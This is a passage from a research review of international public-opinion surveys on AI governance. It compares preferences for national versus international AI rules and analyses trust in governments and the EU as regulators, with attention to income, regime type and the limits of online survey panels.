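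Real opinion is probably not this lopsided, since even the people least willing to give up sovereignty showed no preference for national rules. In about 18,000 pairs, or one in seven, the two proposals differed only in level. The share of these pairs won by the international proposal would be a much better estimate of how a majority would vote.

### Options the experiment left out

Like the Melbourne and KPMG survey, the experiment had no local or regional level, so some of the German preference for international rules may be support for the EU. It also did not let respondents combine levels. Someone who wants countries to agree on minimum standards and then add their own laws might choose either level, or ignore the level and decide by the other features, which would make the effect of level smaller.

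An American survey with a longer list produced a different picture. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems. Respondents chose one answer from seven:

- the US government
- a foreign government
- private firms
- a public-private partnership
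- a multinational partnership
- no oversight necessary
- none of the above

"None of the above" was the most common answer. Among people who chose another option, more than half picked either a multinational or a public-private partnership, ahead of both the US government and private firms. A public-private partnership can be entirely American, so this does not show that most Americans want international oversight. The question was also about who should run AI systems, not who should write the rules.

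The survey suggests that Americans who see overseeing AI as more important lean more towards international arrangements. For each extra point of importance on a ten-point scale, the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" rose by about 23%, and the odds of choosing the US government rose by about 12%. People who worried about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms. Sargent and colleagues conclude that Americans see AI as a contest between countries but still consider international bodies plausible overseers.

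The 2023 poll of US voters found a clear lead for international regulation, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg found none two years later. Opinion may have changed, but the two results are not good evidence of a trend, because the poll asked about the level of governance directly, while their experiment made respondents weigh it against safety.

### Whether governments are out of step with their publics

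Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that there is a "systematic misalignment" between the dominant approaches to regulation and what citizens want. Across the seven countries, the most popular combination is international safety rules written by governments, which they estimate people would choose about 59% of the time. The least popular is national rules written by firms to promote innovation, at about 41%. They compare the first to the EU's AI Act and the second to the current American approach.

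By the paper's own comparison, the EU's approach is in line with public opinion. Germany is the only EU member in the experiment, and German respondents favoured all three features of the popular combination. The match is least certain on the level of governance, because the AI Act is regional and nobody asked Germans whether they would prefer rules that also bound the United States or China.

China does not fit the claim well either. Chinese respondents most favoured national rules written by the government, whether these promoted safety or innovation. China's diplomacy is, if anything, more open to international rules than those choices were. China is not opposed to international oversight of AI within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Gold writes in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) that President Trump's position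 contrasts even with Chinese leader Xi Jinping's. Chinese respondents would probably not object to this openness, since they rated international proposals favourably.

The United States is the strongest case for misalignment. In June 2026, a senior State Department official told a summit in Washington that governments should treat AI mainly as an opportunity, not something to restrict, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). In September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports. He also promised that the country would lead in AI safely and responsibly, so his administration would dispute that it has chosen innovation over safety.

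Lundgren and Tallberg's estimates predict that American respondents would choose national, innovation-focused rules written by firms about 40% of the time, and international, safety-focused rules written by governments about 60% of the time. Of that 20-point gap, 16.8 points come from the preference for safety, 2.8 from the preference for government and only 0.4 from whether the rules are national or international. American policy therefore differs greatly from public opinion on the purpose of AI rules, but this experiment gives almost no evidence that it differs on whether they should be national. Trump's outright rejection of international control still goes further than these answers support, because people who are indifferent between national and international rules have no reason to rule either out.

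## Trust in governments and international bodies as AI regulators

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on a 25-country Pew Research Center survey, which found that people generally trust their own country and the EU to regulate AI more than they trust the United States or China. A median of 55% trust their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53% for the EU, 37% for the US and 27% for China. Trust might help explain why some people prefer national rules and others prefer international ones, since people who doubt their own government may want somebody else to write the rules.

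### Whom people trust in 25 countries

Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, and 3,605 Americans in March. Interviewers phoned people in 13 countries, including all ten in Europe, and met people face to face in ten others, including India, Nigeria and Brazil. In Australia and the US, Pew used panels that recruit members by random sampling. The survey therefore reached people who rarely go online, whom the other large studies tend to miss.

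The table shows the share with a lot of trust or some trust in each regulator, for 16 of the 25 countries.

| Country | Own country | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% |
| Indonesia | 74% | 58% | 54% | 64% |
| Israel | 72% | 54% | 70% | 22% |
| Germany | 70% | 71% | 33% | 23% |
| Netherlands | 68% | 68% | 35% | 25% |
| South Africa | 64% | 42% | 50% | 57% |
| United Kingdom | 57% | 56% | 37% | 24% |
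| Hungary | 56% | 56% | 56% | 43% |
| Kenya | 54% | 58% | 62% | 61% |
| Poland | 53% | 44% | 37% | 13% |
| France | 47% | 47% | 21% | 17% |
| Nigeria | 46% | 72% | 79% | 79% |
| United States | 44% | 43% | – | 13% |
| Italy | 37% | 42% | 32% | 33% |
| Brazil | 36% | 26% | 35% | 32% |
| Greece | 22% | 38% | 37% | 34% |

People trusted their own country most to regulate AI in only 13 of the 25 countries, and in five of those 13 its lead was one or two points. In Greece, Kenya and Nigeria, people trusted each of the EU, the US and China more than their own country.

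Pew did not ask about the UN, so the EU is the only body above the national level in these results. Sixteen of the 25 publics surveyed are in countries outside the EU, which does not make rules on their behalf. Trust in the EU is only slightly lower in those countries, with a median of 48%, than in the nine member states, where the median is 54%. These results do not show whether people would trust a global regulator in which their own country had a seat.

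### Trust in a country and trust in its government

Many of these answers probably reflect a general feeling about a country more than a judgement of its AI policy. Fewer than half of Indian adults had heard or read even a little about AI, yet 89% trusted India to regulate it, so at least about four in ten must have trusted their country to regulate a technology they knew almost nothing about. Trust in foreign regulators also follows people's general opinion of them. In Poland, 61% of people with a favourable view of the EU trusted it on AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavourable view. In Turkey, the equivalent figures for the US were 57% and 12%.

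People also seem to trust a government less than a country to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that in 2024, 62% of Americans had little or no confidence in "the U.S. government" to regulate AI effectively, and that 67% did in February 2026. In March 2025, however, only 47% had little or no trust in the US as a regulator of AI. The difference in wording is a simpler explanation than a sharp improvement in opinion followed by a collapse.

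Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that an average of 54% across 30 countries trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, close to Pew's median. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* gives the same average, with Singapore highest at 81% and the US lowest at 31%. That US figure is 13 points below Pew's figure for American trust in the US.

In their seven-country experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg found that people generally had more confidence in technology companies than in their government, especially in India and South Africa. Yet large majorities of Pew's respondents in both countries trusted their own country on AI. The samples and questions differ, and Lundgren and Tallberg's Indian respondents were online and mostly well educated. Still, Pew's 89% figure for India is not a reliable measure of how much Indians trust their national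 government.

### Differences by party, ideology and age

Europeans who like right-wing populist parties are less likely to trust the EU to regulate AI. The gap is widest in Germany, where 43% of people with a favourable view of the Alternative for Germany (AfD) trust the EU, compared with 78% of everyone else. It is narrowest in the Netherlands, where 60% of people with a favourable view of the Party for Freedom trust the EU, compared with 72% of everyone else. Dutch people who like the Party for Freedom are still more likely to trust the EU than the average person in France, Italy, Poland or Greece.

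These voters tend to trust the US more than other Europeans do, so they do not distrust foreign regulators in general. In 15 countries, people on the right also trust the US on AI more than people on the left do, and the gap reaches 38 points in Australia (53% and 15%). Pew carried out the survey in the first months of President Trump's second term, so some of this probably reflects views of him. In some countries, people on the left are more likely to trust the EU. In the Netherlands, 85% of people on the left trust it, compared with 61% on the right.

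Age differences in trust are most pronounced for China. In 19 countries, adults under 35 are more likely than those aged 50 and over to trust China to regulate AI. In Spain, 54% of the younger group trust it, compared with 21% of the older group. Younger adults are also more likely to trust the US in ten countries, though the gap is usually smaller. Trust in the EU is higher among people with more education in 19 countries. In the United Kingdom, 67% of people with a postsecondary education trust the EU, compared with 49% of those without one.

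People's trust in their own country to regulate AI depends partly on who governs it. In most of the countries surveyed, supporters of the governing party were more trusting than other people. In the United States in 2024, under President Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI. By February 2026, under President Trump, the figures were 61% and 74%. Federal AI policy also changed in that time, but Republicans and Democrats moved in opposite directions, so many people were probably judging the administration as a whole.

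### How Americans and Chinese people see each other

*Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) reports parallel surveys in the US and China, the two leading AI powers. Respondents in both countries trusted their own government most and the rival country least, with the EU, technology firms and research institutes in between.

Li attributes the pattern to geopolitical competition and to people's tendency to favour their own group. The result for Americans partly matches Pew's finding that only 13% of them trusted China on AI. However, Pew's respondents trusted the US and the EU almost equally, at 44% and 43%. Americans may therefore distinguish more sharply between friendly and hostile regulators than between domestic and foreign ones. Pew did not survey China, so its data cannot be used to check the Chinese result.

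*Public Trust Toward Global AI Governance in Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2025), an earlier account of the surveys, describes Li's question as being about trust in each actor to lead global AI governance. A Chinese respondent who most trusts Beijing to lead may well want international rules, as long as China shapes them. This would fit the seven-country experiment, where Chinese respondents chose national rules over international ones but still rated the international ones favourably. Both publics could then support international governance but disagree completely about who should lead it.

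Respondents who thought AI benefits society, and those who supported international cooperation, trusted a broad set of actors more, including the rival state. Pew found something similar. In Mexico, 56% of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted China to regulate it, compared with 32% of those who were mainly concerned.

Li suggests that messages about shared benefits and collaboration may help narrow the gaps in trust. That is possible, but the surveys show only that these attitudes are correlated. People who are trusting by nature may be more willing to cooperate with other countries and more likely to believe in AI's benefits. If so, a campaign about the benefits might not make anyone trust the rival more. Some of the correlation could also come from respondents who tend to choose high numbers on every scale.

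### Why Americans chose partnerships

In a survey of Americans by Sargent and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, most respondents who named an institution to run advanced AI chose a multinational or a public-private partnership. However, RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that 72% of respondents to the same survey rated the importance of US leadership in AI at six or more out of ten, and 37% gave it a ten. The figures for concern about Chinese leadership were almost identical.

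In Sargent and colleagues' regression, people who valued US leadership more were also more likely to choose a multinational partnership over "none of the above", with their other attitudes held constant. This makes it unlikely that patriots chose the US government while a separate, less competitive minority chose partnerships.

The same estimates make it possible to compare the US government with a multinational partnership directly:

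- Each extra point of importance attached to US leadership raised the odds of choosing the US government over a multinational partnership by about 7%.
- Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership raised those odds by about 20%, so a four-point difference in concern roughly doubled them.

Sargent and colleagues did not test these comparisons, so the smaller difference may be due to chance. The estimates suggest that fear of China turns Americans away from multinational oversight more than pride in American leadership does. That makes sense if respondents imagined different partners, since the question did not name the member countries. A partnership with Canada and Germany could help the US stay ahead of China, while one that included China might do the opposite.

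It remains to explain why Americans showed no preference between national and international rules in Lundgren and Tallberg's forced choice, eight months later. The two surveys asked about different things, but their lists of options may matter even more. Sargent and colleagues offered one multinational option and three that could be entirely American. Suppose that 100 people chose as follows:

- 27 chose a multinational partnership.
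- 27 chose a public-private partnership.
- 24 chose the US government.
- 18 chose private firms.
- 4 chose something else.

In this invented example, more than half chose a partnership, and the multinational partnership tied for first. But 69 people chose an arrangement that could be purely American. If they had only two levels to choose from, many of them would probably prefer national rules.

The forced choice also did not offer "none of the above", the popular answer that Sargent and colleagues treat as having no opinion. People without an opinion therefore had to pick one of the options, which pulls the result towards 50%.

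A third possibility is that opposing preferences among Americans cancel out. If Republicans lean towards national rules and other Americans towards international ones, the average could be close to zero. *AI Governance*, by the American AI policy organisation Fathom, reports that Republicans were the only group to prefer national control to international coordination on slowing the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Lundgren and Tallberg found that ideology hardly affects the preferred level, but they pooled seven countries and measured ideology through views on income equality, public ownership and welfare. A split between American parties could easily go undetected in that comparison.

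Fathom also shows that answers depend heavily on what a question mentions. Although 83% of Americans supported slowing AGI until people understand its risks better, respondents were almost evenly split on international coordination to manage the slowdown. Support fell further when the question made clear that the US would give up some control over its own AI decisions. By contrast, Gallup found majorities for both government regulation and multilateral cooperation in developing AI. Americans seem to approve of multinational arrangements as long as the question does not set them against American control.

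### Two accounts of how trust affects the preferred level

Trust could affect people's preferred level of governance in two ways. On the substitution account, people who distrust their own government look for a replacement, such as an international body. A Greek who thinks the Greek government will never enforce an AI law might be glad to leave the job to the EU. On the carry-over account, people bring the same general trust or distrust to institutions at every level, so the same Greek would expect little from the EU either.

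The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they partly concern different quantities. Suppose that a person's trust in the national government is *g* + *n* and her trust in an international body is *g* + *i*, where *g* is her general trust in institutions and *n* and *i* are her particular views of each one. If people differ a lot in *g*, those who trust one institution will tend to trust the other, as the carry-over account predicts. But a person's choice between the two depends on *i* − *n*, which does not include *g*. Someone who trusts every institution and someone who trusts none could therefore be equally undecided between national and international rules.

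According to the substitution account, people who distrust their government turn to international bodies instead. This could be true even if trust in governments and trust in international bodies are positively correlated. A better test is whether people who distrust their government are more likely to choose international rules when they have to pick between national and international ones.

### What Pew's countries show

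The carry-over account fits the data well within the EU. Across the nine member states in Pew's survey, the correlation between trust in one's own country and trust in the EU is 0.90. Germans and the Dutch trust both, while Italians and Greeks don't trust either very much. Across the 16 countries outside the EU, the correlation is only about 0.36, which could easily be due to chance with so few countries.

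Greece also partly supports the substitution account. Greeks have little trust in the EU by European standards, but they trust it 16 points more than they trust their own country. Elsewhere in the EU, the gap is never more than nine points. The tendency is stronger in Nigeria, where 46% trust their own country and over 70% trust each of the other three regulators. But low trust at home does not reliably lead people to trust a foreign or regional regulator. Only 36% of Brazilians and 33% of Argentines trust their own country, and they trust the EU even less.

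National averages can also hide people who trust the EU instead of their own country to regulate AI. In Hungary, 56% trusted their own country and 56% trusted the EU, but these were not necessarily the same people. Only 45% of those with a favourable view of Fidesz, the governing party at the time, trusted the EU, compared with 65% of other Hungarians. If Fidesz supporters trusted Hungary more than other people did, as governing parties' supporters did in most countries, then the government's opponents were the ones relying on the EU. In Germany, people with a favourable view of the AfD distrusted the EU even though the party was in opposition. A party's view of the EU may matter more than whether its supporters trust the government of the day.

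Enthusiasm for AI seems to go with greater trust in regulators generally. Among Greeks who are mainly excited about AI, 51% trust Greece to regulate it and 62% trust the EU. Among those who are mainly concerned, 16% trust Greece and 30% trust the EU. The EU's lead is similar in the two groups, at 11 and 14 points, so making Greeks more optimistic about AI might raise their trust in both regulators without changing which one they trust more.

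### Trust in the seven-country experiment

Lundgren and Tallberg come closer to testing the substitution account because their experiment measured both trust and choices. They compared the more trusting half of respondents with the less trusting half, separately for trust in the government, the UN and technology companies.

People with more trust in the UN preferred international rules slightly more than people with less. The gap was small even though the UN is the best-known international body. This may be because many people who trust the UN also trust their own government, and so have no strong reason to prefer international rules to national ones. Respondents may also not have had the UN in mind, because the proposals did not name it.

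The main difference Lundgren and Tallberg describe between people with high and low trust in government is that those with more trust were keener on government rules, as opposed to rules written by technology firms. Distrust of government therefore seems to move people towards companies at least as much as towards international bodies. GovAI (2019), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, found a similar tendency in the US, where people trusted technology companies and non-governmental organizations more than the government to manage AI.

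This makes sense because international proposals in the experiment still came from either government authorities or technology firms, so choosing the international level was not a way to avoid governments. The same is true of most treaties. A Brazilian who distrusts Brazil's government might not feel safer with an agreement that the same government negotiates and enforces. The EU is a better test of whether people who distrust their own government will turn to an international body instead, since it has its own parliament, court and power to fine companies.

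The correlations also suggest that distrust of government does not turn people into internationalists. If it did, trust in government and internationalism should be clearly negatively correlated, but they are almost unrelated (0.01). Trust in government and trust in technology companies have a correlation of 0.44, which supports the idea that people carry some trust from one kind of institution to another.

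The correlation of 0.01 between trust in government and internationalism is less of a problem for the idea that trust in government carries over to international bodies, because internationalism is a view about cooperation, not a form of trust. A person can want countries to work together and still think the UN is useless. The correlation between trust in government and trust in the UN would be more relevant, but Lundgren and Tallberg do not report it. Differences in response style would also push these correlations upwards, so the true correlation between trust in government and internationalism may be slightly negative.

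Differences between countries do not support substitution either. Six of the seven countries were also in Pew's survey. Indians had by far the most trust in their own country and the second-strongest preference for international AI rules, while Americans had the second-lowest trust of the six and no preference. Substitution would tend to produce roughly the reverse, but six countries are too few to establish a pattern.

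People can trust an international body without preferring international rules, and this is clearest among higher-status groups. In earlier work, Tallberg, Dellmuth, Scholte and Verhaegen (2022) studied the gap between elites and ordinary citizens in how legitimate they consider international organizations. Some results on AI fit such a gap. More educated people trust the EU more in most of Pew's countries, and in the RAND survey, Americans with household incomes above $50,000 had more than twice the odds of the poorest group of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above". But when Lundgren and Tallberg made people choose between levels, the difference between elites and other respondents was not statistically significant. Educated people may trust many institutions more, including national ones.

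The substitution account could be tested in the United States, where Democrats lost confidence in the government as an AI regulator after Trump returned to office and Republicans gained some. If distrust drives people towards international rules, Democrats should now favour them more than they did in 2024, and Republicans less. Fathom found that only Republicans prefer national control, which is consistent with this, but they may have preferred it under Biden too. Testing the account would require polls that asked the same question under both presidents.

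Lundgren and Tallberg's data would allow a more direct test without a new survey. Their respondents rated their trust in the government and the UN on the same seven-point scale, so researchers could subtract one rating from the other and group people by the difference. This would remove general trust from the comparison, along with most of the effect of some people giving high or low ratings throughout. Researchers could then look only at pairs of proposals that differed in level and nothing else. If the substitution account is right, people who trust the UN much more than their own government should choose the international proposal in a clear majority of these pairs. A new survey that asked about trust first would still be a useful check, because these respondents rated their trust after making their choices.

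## National income and a country's position in AI

People in emerging economies use and trust AI more than people in advanced economies do, and more of them think it is already regulated too much. But there is little evidence that the two groups differ on the level at which AI should be governed. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment, the average preference for international rules is almost the same in high-income and upper-middle-income countries. The clearest differences separate the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, from the other five countries.

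### Liking AI, wanting rules and choosing a level

Gillespie and colleagues divided their 47 countries into 30 advanced and 17 emerging economies, following the International Monetary Fund.

| Share of people who | Emerging economies | Advanced economies |
|---|---|---|
| use AI at least every few months | 80% | 58% |
| trust AI systems | 57% | 39% |
| accept the use of AI | 84% | 65% |
| think current laws and safeguards are sufficient | 55% | 37% |
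| think there is already too much regulation of AI | 38% | 20% |
| have moderate or high confidence in big technology companies | 84% | 64% |
| have moderate or high confidence in their government | 65% | 58% |

The figures on use, trust and acceptance show how much people like AI. The answers about safeguards and excessive regulation show how strict they want the rules to be, and the confidence figures show whom they trust to develop and use AI in the public interest. None of these results show who people think should make the rules.

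Both groups approve of international law. The study's chapter on regulation charts the answers for each country but gives no figures comparing the two groups. KPMG's *Trust attitudes and use of AI China snapshot* (2025), one of the accompanying country summaries, lists government oversight, an independent regulator and co-regulation with industry as what people in China expect, but omits international law, the most popular option in most countries. The omission is a small clue that fits the Chinese preference for national rules in the experiment, but at least 60% of Chinese respondents also agreed with international law.

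People who see little need for AI regulation may still prefer international rules, as India shows. Fewer than half of Indians saw a need for AI regulation, and 73% thought current safeguards were sufficient, according to KPMG's *Trust attitudes and use of AI India snapshot* (2025). In the seven-country experiment, Indians showed the weakest support for regulating AI, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale, but the second-strongest preference for international rules. Chinese respondents showed the strongest support for regulation, at 5.6, and were the only ones to prefer national rules. Response style may have raised the Chinese score, but it cannot explain Indians' strong preference for international rules.

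Internationalism and support for AI regulation are also only weakly related among individuals. Lundgren and Tallberg found a correlation of 0.23 between the two, and part of it may come from respondents' tendency to agree with survey statements.

People can like AI and still want more regulation. Hampson and colleagues report that support for government regulation is strongest where people are most positive about AI's benefits. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, people in emerging economies were more enthusiastic about AI than people in advanced ones, but about as concerned about its risks (78% compared with 79%).

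The "emerging" category is also a poor proxy for low income, since it includes Poland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are much richer than India or Nigeria. Majorities in only four countries (India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates) said there is too much AI regulation. The last two are wealthy oil exporters, so low income cannot explain the result there. Melbourne Business School suggests that AI offers people in emerging economies greater relative benefits, which encourages them to trust and use it. This is a reasonable explanation for their enthusiasm, but it doesn't obviously imply anything about how much governance they want.

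The gap in confidence between the two groups of countries is 20 points for big technology companies but only seven for governments. This is relevant to Gillespie and colleagues' suggestion that people favour international law because national rules would not reach many foreign companies. If distrust of those companies were the main motive, people who have confidence in them should care less about international rules. Yet Indians favour international rules even though over 90% of them have at least moderate confidence in big technology companies. However, people can trust a company and still doubt that their own government could control it.

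### Income in the seven-country experiment

Lundgren and Tallberg described their seven countries by World Bank income group. Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States are high-income; Brazil, China and South Africa are upper-middle-income; and India is lower-middle-income. These groups still hold, because none of the seven is among the six countries that the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) lists as having moved up in July 2026.

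The researchers did not compare income groups. The averages below were calculated separately, using their country estimates and weighting each country equally. The table shows feature effects in percentage points.

| Countries | Safety instead of innovation | Government instead of firms | International instead of national |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income: Germany, UK, US | +20.0 | +4.6 | +2.6 |
| Upper-middle income: Brazil, China, South Africa | +8.3 | +1.6 | +2.5 |
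| Lower-middle income: India | +3.0 | +1.6 | +5.4 |
| High income without the US | +21.6 | +5.4 | +3.8 |
| Upper-middle income without China | +11.8 | −2.8 | +5.8 |

With all seven countries included, the preference for international rules is nearly the same in the high-income and upper-middle-income groups. It is higher in India, but one country cannot represent an income group. Without the United States and China, the preference is +3.8 in Germany and the United Kingdom, +5.8 in Brazil and South Africa, and +5.4 in India. Outside the two AI powers, poorer countries may therefore lean slightly more towards international rules.

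That pattern could easily be due to chance. The relevant measure is the standard error, which describes how much an estimate would typically vary from one sample to another. It is 1.58 points for South Africa and 0.67 for Germany. For a difference between two independent samples, the standard error is the square root of the sum of the two squares:

√(1.58² + 0.67²) = 1.72

South Africa's preference for international rules is 2.85 points stronger than Germany's, which is 1.7 times the standard error. Researchers usually require a ratio of about two before they call a difference statistically significant. China and Germany are 8.2 points apart with a standard error of 0.95, a ratio of 8.6, so chance is not a credible explanation for that difference.

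The same method gives a ratio of 1.7 for the two-point gap between the high-income and upper-middle-income groups when the United States and China are excluded, and 1.8 for India and the three high-income countries. These results are compatible with a gap of four or five points, so they do not rule out an effect of income. But they are too uncertain to support the claim that people in poorer countries are more internationalist about AI.

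Standard errors also understate the uncertainty here, because they only reflect which people happened to answer in each country, not the choice of countries. The upper-middle-income average might be quite different with Indonesia or Mexico in place of Brazil. None of the seven countries is in the World Bank's low-income group, which makes up 11% of the economies it classifies.

Income seems to matter much more for the preferred purpose of AI rules than for the preferred level. The preference for safety is 11.7 points stronger in the high-income group than in the upper-middle-income group, about 13 times the standard error, and it is weaker still in India. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may put more weight on growth from technology because of those countries' stage of development and large AI sectors. They also note that Brazilians and South Africans are more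 open to rules written by firms, and cite research showing that people favour alternatives to the state where it is less able to govern complex technologies. The experiment would probably have detected a similarly large income difference in the preferred level.

### Being a leading AI power

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that Americans and Chinese people are less willing to embrace international rules because their countries dominate AI. They cite research on trade and environmental politics, which finds that people's preferences reflect their country's competitive position. Shared rules could limit the advantage of a country with leading AI companies, which can already influence the technology through its own laws. Countries that import most of their AI have little influence unless they act with others.

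Comparing each AI power with a fairly similar country is a useful check:

- Germany and the United States are both rich liberal democracies, and about half of adults in each have heard or read a lot about AI. The preference for international rules is 3.8 points stronger in Germany, with a standard error of 0.9.
- India and China are both emerging economies where large majorities think current AI safeguards are sufficient and people care relatively little about safety. The preference for international rules is 9.5 points stronger in India, with a standard error of 1.6.

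In both comparisons, people in the AI power are less supportive of international rules. Income cannot explain this, because the countries in each pair are much closer in income than the United States is to China.

Leading in AI may make people less keen on international rules, but this explanation should be treated with caution. None of the eight predictions the researchers registered before the survey was about differences between countries, so they are explaining a pattern they had already seen. The explanation also doesn't account for the 4.4-point difference between Americans and Chinese people, which has a standard error of about one. Something else must make Chinese people actively prefer national rules.

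The preference for international governance also does not clearly weaken as a country's position in AI improves. Germany, India and the United Kingdom are also in the top ten of the ranking that Lundgren and Tallberg use, the Global AI Index by the news organisation Tortoise Media. The effect of "international" averages 4.3 points in these three countries, compared with 5.8 in Brazil and South Africa, which are outside the top ten. The difference of 1.5 points has a standard error of 1.1. If a country's position matters, it seems to matter mostly at the very top, where there are only two countries to study.

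The United States and China are also rivals. Americans who see "rules agreed internationally by many countries" may imagine having to bargain with China, and Chinese respondents may imagine having to bargain with the United States. That could produce the same results even if nobody thought about protecting a lead in AI. The RAND survey of Americans gives this explanation some support, because concern about Chinese leadership seemed to turn people away from multinational partnerships more than attachment to American leadership did. The effects of rivalry and competitive advantage would be easier to separate in countries that have strong AI companies but no comparable rival.

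### Political regime

China is the only closed autocracy in the experiment, so its political system could explain its unusual result just as well as its position in AI could. Regime type explains much less of the variation among the other six countries. India, which Lundgren and Tallberg list as an electoral autocracy, has a stronger preference for international rules than Germany or the United Kingdom. The United States and South Africa, both listed as liberal democracies, are almost seven points apart.

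*Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) is the most thorough study of regime type and attitudes to AI, though it does not cover the level of governance. It combined the Melbourne and KPMG data with the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index and found that people in less democratic countries trust AI more, accept it more and see it as more trustworthy. Accounting for democracy shrank the gap between emerging and advanced economies by 35% to 40%.

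They then also adjusted for age, gender, education, income per person and AI literacy. A country five points higher on the democracy index still scored about 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on acceptance and perceived trustworthiness, on what they describe as seven-point scales. The link with trust in AI was no longer statistically significant. The pattern for acceptance and trustworthiness also held with democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom, so AI's influence on politics is less likely to explain it. But the adjusted model has 11 explanatory variables and only 47 countries, so its estimates are fragile.

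These results suggest that income does not explain every contrast between emerging and advanced economies. Some of the greater enthusiasm for AI in emerging economies is associated with weaker democracy instead. Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people in less democratic countries may be more used to opaque decisions or more deferential to authority.

Deference might also lead people to prefer rules made by their own government. This fits the Chinese respondents, who strongly favoured both government rules and national ones, but not the Indian respondents, who showed no clear preference for government over firms and favoured international rules.

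Researchers could repeat the analysis with agreement on international law as the outcome. Kiss and Rosa-García have published their data and code, and the Melbourne and KPMG survey asked about international law in all 47 countries. Comparing each country's support for international law with its support for national regulation would remove much of the effect of people's tendency to agree with survey statements.

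### Awareness of AI and the limits of online panels

People in richer countries have heard more about AI. Poushter and colleagues found that around half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard or read a lot about it, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. People who know little about AI might answer a question about its governance based on their general view of international cooperation. The preferred level could therefore depend on awareness, and indirectly on income.

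But awareness does not explain the main differences in the experiment. Germans and Americans have heard about the same amount about AI, yet they differ clearly on international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg also asked respondents three factual questions about AI. Those who answered all three correctly more strongly preferred government rules to rules by firms, but Lundgren and Tallberg report no such difference for national versus international rules.

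Awareness figures help show whom the online surveys miss. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, people in emerging economies appear to know more about AI than people in advanced ones. In emerging economies, 64% reported at least moderate knowledge and 50% had some AI training, compared with 46% and 32% in advanced economies. Among Indian respondents, 92% said they use AI at least every few months. But when Pew interviewed Indians face to face a few months later, fewer than half had heard or read even a little about AI, so the two samples cannot both represent Indian adults in general.

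The likely reason is that online panels reach very different parts of the population in different countries. To join one, a person needs to have internet access, read well enough to complete questionnaires, and come across the panel. Most adults in rich countries meet these conditions. In poorer countries, the people who do are more likely to be urban, educated and comfortable with technology. Online surveys may therefore compare a fairly broad group of Germans with a privileged group of Indians. Gillespie and colleagues found that the differences between emerging and advanced economies remained when they controlled for age and education, but those controls use data only from people who took the survey.

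Survey weights help up to a point. In the seven-country experiment, the weights reach 17 in India, and their spread suggests that the 107 or so Indians in the lowest education band make up roughly half of the weighted Indian sample. South Africa has a similar problem, with about 77 such respondents and weights of up to 16. The United Kingdom also has weights that high, so the problem is not limited to poorer countries.

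A sample with small weights can also be unrepresentative. In China, 15% of respondents were in the lowest education band and no weight was above 2.05, so even after weighting, this band can make up at most about 30% of the sample. That is probably well below its share of Chinese adults.

A more basic problem is that weights cannot supply the views of people outside the panel. An Indian who left school early but belongs to an online survey panel may have little in common with a farm worker who has never used the internet. If their views differ, giving the panel member more weight does not make the estimate more accurate. Lundgren and Tallberg found similar preferences without weights, but this suggests only that education makes little difference within the panel.

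Face-to-face surveys could reach many of those people. Pew already conducts them in India and nine other countries, but its AI questions did not cover whether rules should be national or international. Interviewers could add one question on whether each country should set its own AI rules or many countries should agree on them together. They could also record how many people have no opinion, which the forced choice in the experiment concealed. A full conjoint experiment would be harder, because people would have to compare several features of two proposals, often by listening to them. Some people might also give an interviewer the answer that seems most polite or patriotic.

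Including people the panel did not reach could change the result for India, where international proposals won about 54.7% of their contests against national ones. If the panel represents half of Indian adults, and the other half would choose national rules 55% of the time, international proposals would win 49.9% of contests in the whole population. India's result would then be similar to that of the United States.

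## What kind of international agreement people support

In the largest experiment on the subject, people favoured AI agreements that included most countries, were led by the United Nations and had some form of enforcement. Support for "rules agreed internationally by many countries" doesn't show which of these details people want. Someone who supports such rules might welcome a UN treaty on personal data but reject a treaty on military AI written by China and enforced by foreign inspectors.

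### The six-country experiment

*Mass Politics of Global AI Governance* (Gallego, Kuo and Raviv) surveyed 45,135 adults in China, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States between June and August 2024. Respondents saw pairs of proposed international agreements, chose one from each pair and rated both. Four features of each proposal varied at random.

| Feature | Options |
|---|---|
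| Members | 40, 80, 120 or 160 of the world's 195 countries |
| Who leads the writing | the UN, the EU, the United States, China, or India and Brazil |
| Enforcement | none, domestic, multilateral or global |
| Subject | user data, job displacement, discrimination, misinformation, autonomous weapons, or AI risks in general |

These options combine into 480 possible agreements. Respondents seem to have judged six proposals each, in three pairs, which would give about 135,000 choices. Every proposal was international, so the choices show which agreements people prefer, but not whether they prefer an agreement to national rules.

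Across the six countries combined, people's strongest preference was for broad membership. They also preferred UN leadership, strongly supported some of the enforcement options, and chose agreements on user data more often than agreements on other subjects. Gallego and colleagues presented these results in slides, with charts instead of exact figures. The scales of the country charts run from roughly 40% to 55% of choices, so each feature probably changed a proposal's chances of being chosen by several percentage points.

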